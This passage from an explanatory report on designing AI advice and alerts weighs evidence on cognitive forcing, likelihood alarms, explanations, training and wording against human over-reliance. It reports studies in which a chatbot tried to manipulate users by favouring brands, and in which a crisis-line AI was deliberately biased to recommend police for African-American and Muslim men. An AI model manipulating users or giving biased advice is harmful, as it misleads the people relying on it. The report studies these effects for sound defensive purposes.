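| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
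| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People followed wrong AI advice 64% of the time when they saw it at once and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing prevented some of the harm, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing made no significant difference over all questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

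Buçinca and colleagues report that users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate some friction, but says that people doing routine tasks usually abandon systems that demand thought.

More recent tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback, each person answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both kinds, or neither. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the assumptions questions than with the what-if questions,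 but not significantly lower than with no questions, although the abstract describes the assumptions questions as the most effective at reducing it. The group with the assumptions questions had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjustment for the task and people's traits, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. Because these results conflict, the experiment does not establish a benefit.

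*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by favouring a brand. Without protection, they went along with 71.7% of its manipulative suggestions. A short warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they did not do detectably better than those with no protection, though groups of 30 were too small to reveal modest effects. Writing the reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but the experimenters did not measure attention. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which forcing people to think failed to protect decisions about mental-health emergencies from biased AI advice.

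Answering first has another weakness when the advice agrees with the person's answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. If the person and the system have made the same mistake, this reassurance makes the mistake harder to find.

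### Several options, or the case for and against

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", a system that presents the evidence for and against each possibility, including any the operator suggests, rather than recommending an answer. For a patient with chest pain, it might list which findings fit a heart attack, which fit a blood clot in the lung, and which fit neither. The doctor can then see what each diagnosis leaves unexplained.

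*Show me the evidence* (2026) groups evaluative AI with cognitive forcing because both encourage people to consider the evidence themselves. Explanations and confidence figures are meant to help people judge the system instead.

Clinicians seem willing to work this way. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers gave them separate pieces of AI information and asked them to think aloud. Many found the pieces useful, and they used them to interpret measurements, judge the patient's overall condition, and form or test a treatment plan. The study shows how the design fits into clinical reasoning, but not whether it leads to better decisions.

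Reading several arguments takes longer than reading one answer, and presenting them side by side can make a weak option seem reasonable. The system also chooses which evidence to show. In the Hamburg diversion, software with no traffic data could have listed many points for and against Hanover without mentioning that Hanover's airport was filling up.

### Alerts that state how likely the danger is

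A likelihood alarm has two or more levels that show the operator how probable the danger is. Suppose the alert from the first section had two levels, "probable" for a strong signal and "possible" for a weak one. With a suitable second threshold, its 5,094 alerts might divide as follows.

| Alert | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Possible | 19 | 4,795 | 0.4% |
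| Both together | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The operator can now concentrate on 280 alerts that contain most of the real cases, but may come to ignore "possible" alerts and miss the other 19 real cases.

Some designers support this approach. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends showing calibrated probabilities, meaning events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from using three alert levels instead of two in their cockpit experiments.

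Likelihood is also different from priority, which many control rooms show by colour. A red alarm for a catastrophic event may be false nine times in ten, even if its colour helps operators decide what to do first. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested yellow, orange and red alarms with 92 volunteers running a simulated formaldehyde plant. People with coloured alarms and paper instructions rated their instructions slightly higher than the other groups did, but the paper leaves performance for later analysis.

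### When explanations help

An explanation can make advice easier to check or just more convincing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as something people do when the benefits are worth the effort. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, similarly summarise the research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer is easier than doing the task alone.

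This may explain the good results in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one of its two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers gave some participants only part of the explanation, hoping they would think harder about the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, someone who understands the reason for an answer can probably confirm it quickly.

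In other studies, explanations have increased reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and others, in which people learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model was right.

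People can miss an error even when the explanation contains the clue to it. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, but few participants noticed that an obvious one was missing. An explanation is more likely to help if it directs the operator to something specific that they can check directly, such as a particular gauge.

### Practice with the system's mistakes

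General experience gives limited protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

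Those radiologists had first learned that the system was reliable. Training can instead show people a system's failures. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people managed a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although they still did not check everything.

People may not learn this on the job. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes when these contradicted an AI's suggestions. In an experiment described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the AI became worse partway through a task. People's performance dropped sharply, and they only partly adapted.

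Training can also make people distrust advice whether or not it is correct. In an art task from the same paper, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who resisted it best tended to be less accurate when the AI was right. Trainees should therefore practise with both correct and incorrect advice, and trainers should score them on how well they tell the two apart.

### The wording of advice

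As in the icing experiment, it can matter whether an alert describes a situation or recommends an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of alert on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or the police. An AI either recommended calling the police or flagged the call for a risk of violence. The researchers had trained one version of the AI to do this more often when the man in crisis was African-American or Muslim.

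Without AI, participants showed no significant racial or religious bias. With the biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. With biased flags, the odds did not differ significantly between the two groups. The next table shows how much the AI's output multiplied the odds of calling the police.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
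|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased AI | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased AI | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Others, unbiased AI | 2.87 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Others, biased AI | 3.82 | 0.99 (not significant) |

Flags protected people from the biased AI but also weakened the unbiased AI's influence. Flags had no detectable influence on non-clinicians. Descriptive wording is therefore most useful when the operator knows enough to decide what the description implies.

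Smaller changes in wording may also matter. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool after being told what values it might have. *Shaping Choices* (2025) examines how framing and AI-simplified language influence decisions. Simplifying a warning could unintentionally change its frame, for instance by shortening "unlikely unless the valve is open" to "unlikely".

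### Whether deference is wrong in itself

The case for these designs has so far rested on their results, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that some deference to machines is wrong for other reasons. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which people fail to look at contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which people consider that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form is a kind of negligence, and their argument is mainly about the strong form.

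In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people decided whether to cooperate with a partner in a game of trust. Among those who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

One of Jovchevski and colleagues' arguments concerns agency. If a radiologist sees two well-known signs of cancer but discharges the patient because the software classifies the growth as benign, the radiologist is acting against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this does not cover someone who is unsure and sincerely trusts the system more. But they argue that a person who keeps deferring as the system's errors accumulate may be losing the ability to revise beliefs. They add that workplaces can cause this, for instance by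 demanding long justifications for disagreement, until staff no longer feel entitled to decide.

Their other argument is that anyone making a decision that could kill or seriously harm someone has a duty to justify it to those affected, based on the facts of their case. Pointing out that the system is usually right does not meet that duty. They find a mistake made by deferring to the system more troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous machine, because the human was there to exercise moral judgement.

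Two proposed remedies are reflection machines and defeaters. A reflection machine presents the operator with questions, such as whether there is another interpretation or what the system might have missed. A defeater is a built-in signal that gives a reason to doubt the output. It can undercut the advice by showing that the data are unreliable, or rebut it by presenting evidence for a different answer. If software diagnosed one condition, a rebutting defeater might display the laboratory results that fit another.

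Jovchevski and colleagues did not test either tool, and they acknowledge that operators could start treating the questions as a formality or ignore defeaters if there are too many. They also limit their proposal to tasks without severe time pressure. If a language model writes the defeaters after reading the first system's output, that output could also mislead the model. Liu and Gao gave language models computer code with notes from an analysis tool. False assurances that the code contained a safety check reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy. Checking each note separately restored 12 points for one model, but another model's smaller gain was not significant.

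### When friction makes results worse

The main objection to Jovchevski and colleagues is that friction takes time and that independent judgement can harm the people it is supposed to respect. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about 100 patients, and the system is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always defers will be wrong about 20 patients, while one who never defers will be wrong about 80. The system's record in such disagreements is therefore relevant to each patient's case. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree, since they allow that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at a task people cannot verify.

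The meal experiment shows how the balance can shift. Its averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing thus cost about 5 points when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. If w is the share of cases in which the system is wrong, forcing improves accuracy when

w × 19 > (1 − w) × 5

This is true when w is more than about 21%. With a more accurate system, the same forcing would have made results worse. The figures are rough, and the calculation counts all errors equally. If following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, forcing could be justified at a lower error rate.

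A trial with doctors suggests the same. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

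The AI in this trial was good, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when the advice is bad. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and it seems from the transcripts that the AI did not then analyse the case independently, although it was instructed to. A better design would have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

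Scepticism towards AI does not guarantee good results either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms first read by an AI or another person. They were more likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

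### Choosing a design

No single design suits every alert, but four questions narrow the choice.

| Question | What the answer implies |
|---|---|
| How much time is there to check? | If there is too little, automate the response or set a firm rule in advance. With minutes or more, consider asking for a judgement first or showing the case for and against |
| How reliable is the system in ordinary use, and how does it compare with the operator? | If most alerts are false, remove some or grade them by likelihood. If the system is clearly better, limit friction to cases where there is a specific reason for doubt |
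| What independent evidence can the operator see? | If there is some, put it beside the alert. If there is none, an approval button adds delay without a check |
| What does each kind of error cost? | Calculate the threshold for action, F / (F + M), and ask whether any result of a check would move the probability across it |

Designers then need to test their choice with real operators. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 studies closely in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* and found that only 11 had involved users. A good test includes correct alerts, false alerts and dangers that the system misses, and compares the operators' results with those of people working without the system.

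### A reactor alarm

An alarm in a chemical plant might warn that a reactor is overheating and recommend an emergency shutdown. If the alarm is correct, the reactor will be damaged in ten minutes. A shutdown takes three minutes, so the operator has seven minutes to start one. That is enough time to read a second temperature sensor with its own wiring, which takes one minute, but not to send someone to inspect the reactor, which would take twelve.

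One in five of these alarms is real. A needless shutdown costs €50,000 and a missed emergency costs €5 million, so shutting down is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds about 1%. Suppose the second sensor reads high in 99% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms.

| Policy | Needless shutdowns per 100 alarms | Missed emergencies per 100 alarms | Average cost per alarm |
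|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 0 | 20 | €1,000,000 |
| Always shut down | 80 | 0 | €40,000 |
| Shut down only if the second sensor is high | 4 | 0.2 | €12,000 |

The check saves €28,000 per alarm, provided the minute's delay raises the chance of losing the reactor in a real emergency by less than about 2.8 percentage points. The saving also depends on the sensor's quality. If the sensor detected only 90% of real emergencies, a normal reading would still leave a 2.6% chance of danger. That is above the threshold, so the operator should shut down the reactor regardless of the reading, and the check would be pointless.

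With the better sensor, a high reading raises the probability of danger to 83%. The software should shut the reactor down immediately, since asking for approval would only cause delay. A normal reading lowers the probability to about 0.3%, and if the sensors were the only evidence, the software could act on that without asking too. But the operator may have information the software lacks, such as that technicians disconnected the second sensor that morning. Then its normal reading is no evidence of safety, and the probability is still 20%.

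The plant should therefore give the operator a choice when the sensors disagree. Before naming any action, the screen would show that the main sensor is high, the second is normal, and one in five of these alarms is real. It would also show the flow of cooling water and the second sensor's maintenance record. The operator would confirm that the second sensor was working, then choose between shutting down and continuing. Either choice would take one click, with no written explanation required during the emergency. If the operator did not respond within six minutes, the software would shut the reactor down.

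Afterwards, supervisors would review shutdowns and refusals in the same way, judging each by what the operator could have known at the time. In training, operators would practise with real alarms, false alarms and a disconnected second sensor, as well as an emergency in which the main sensor failed and no alarm sounded. The plant would need a separate alert from the second sensor for that emergency, because the measures on the alarm screen cannot help an operator who has no reason to look at it.
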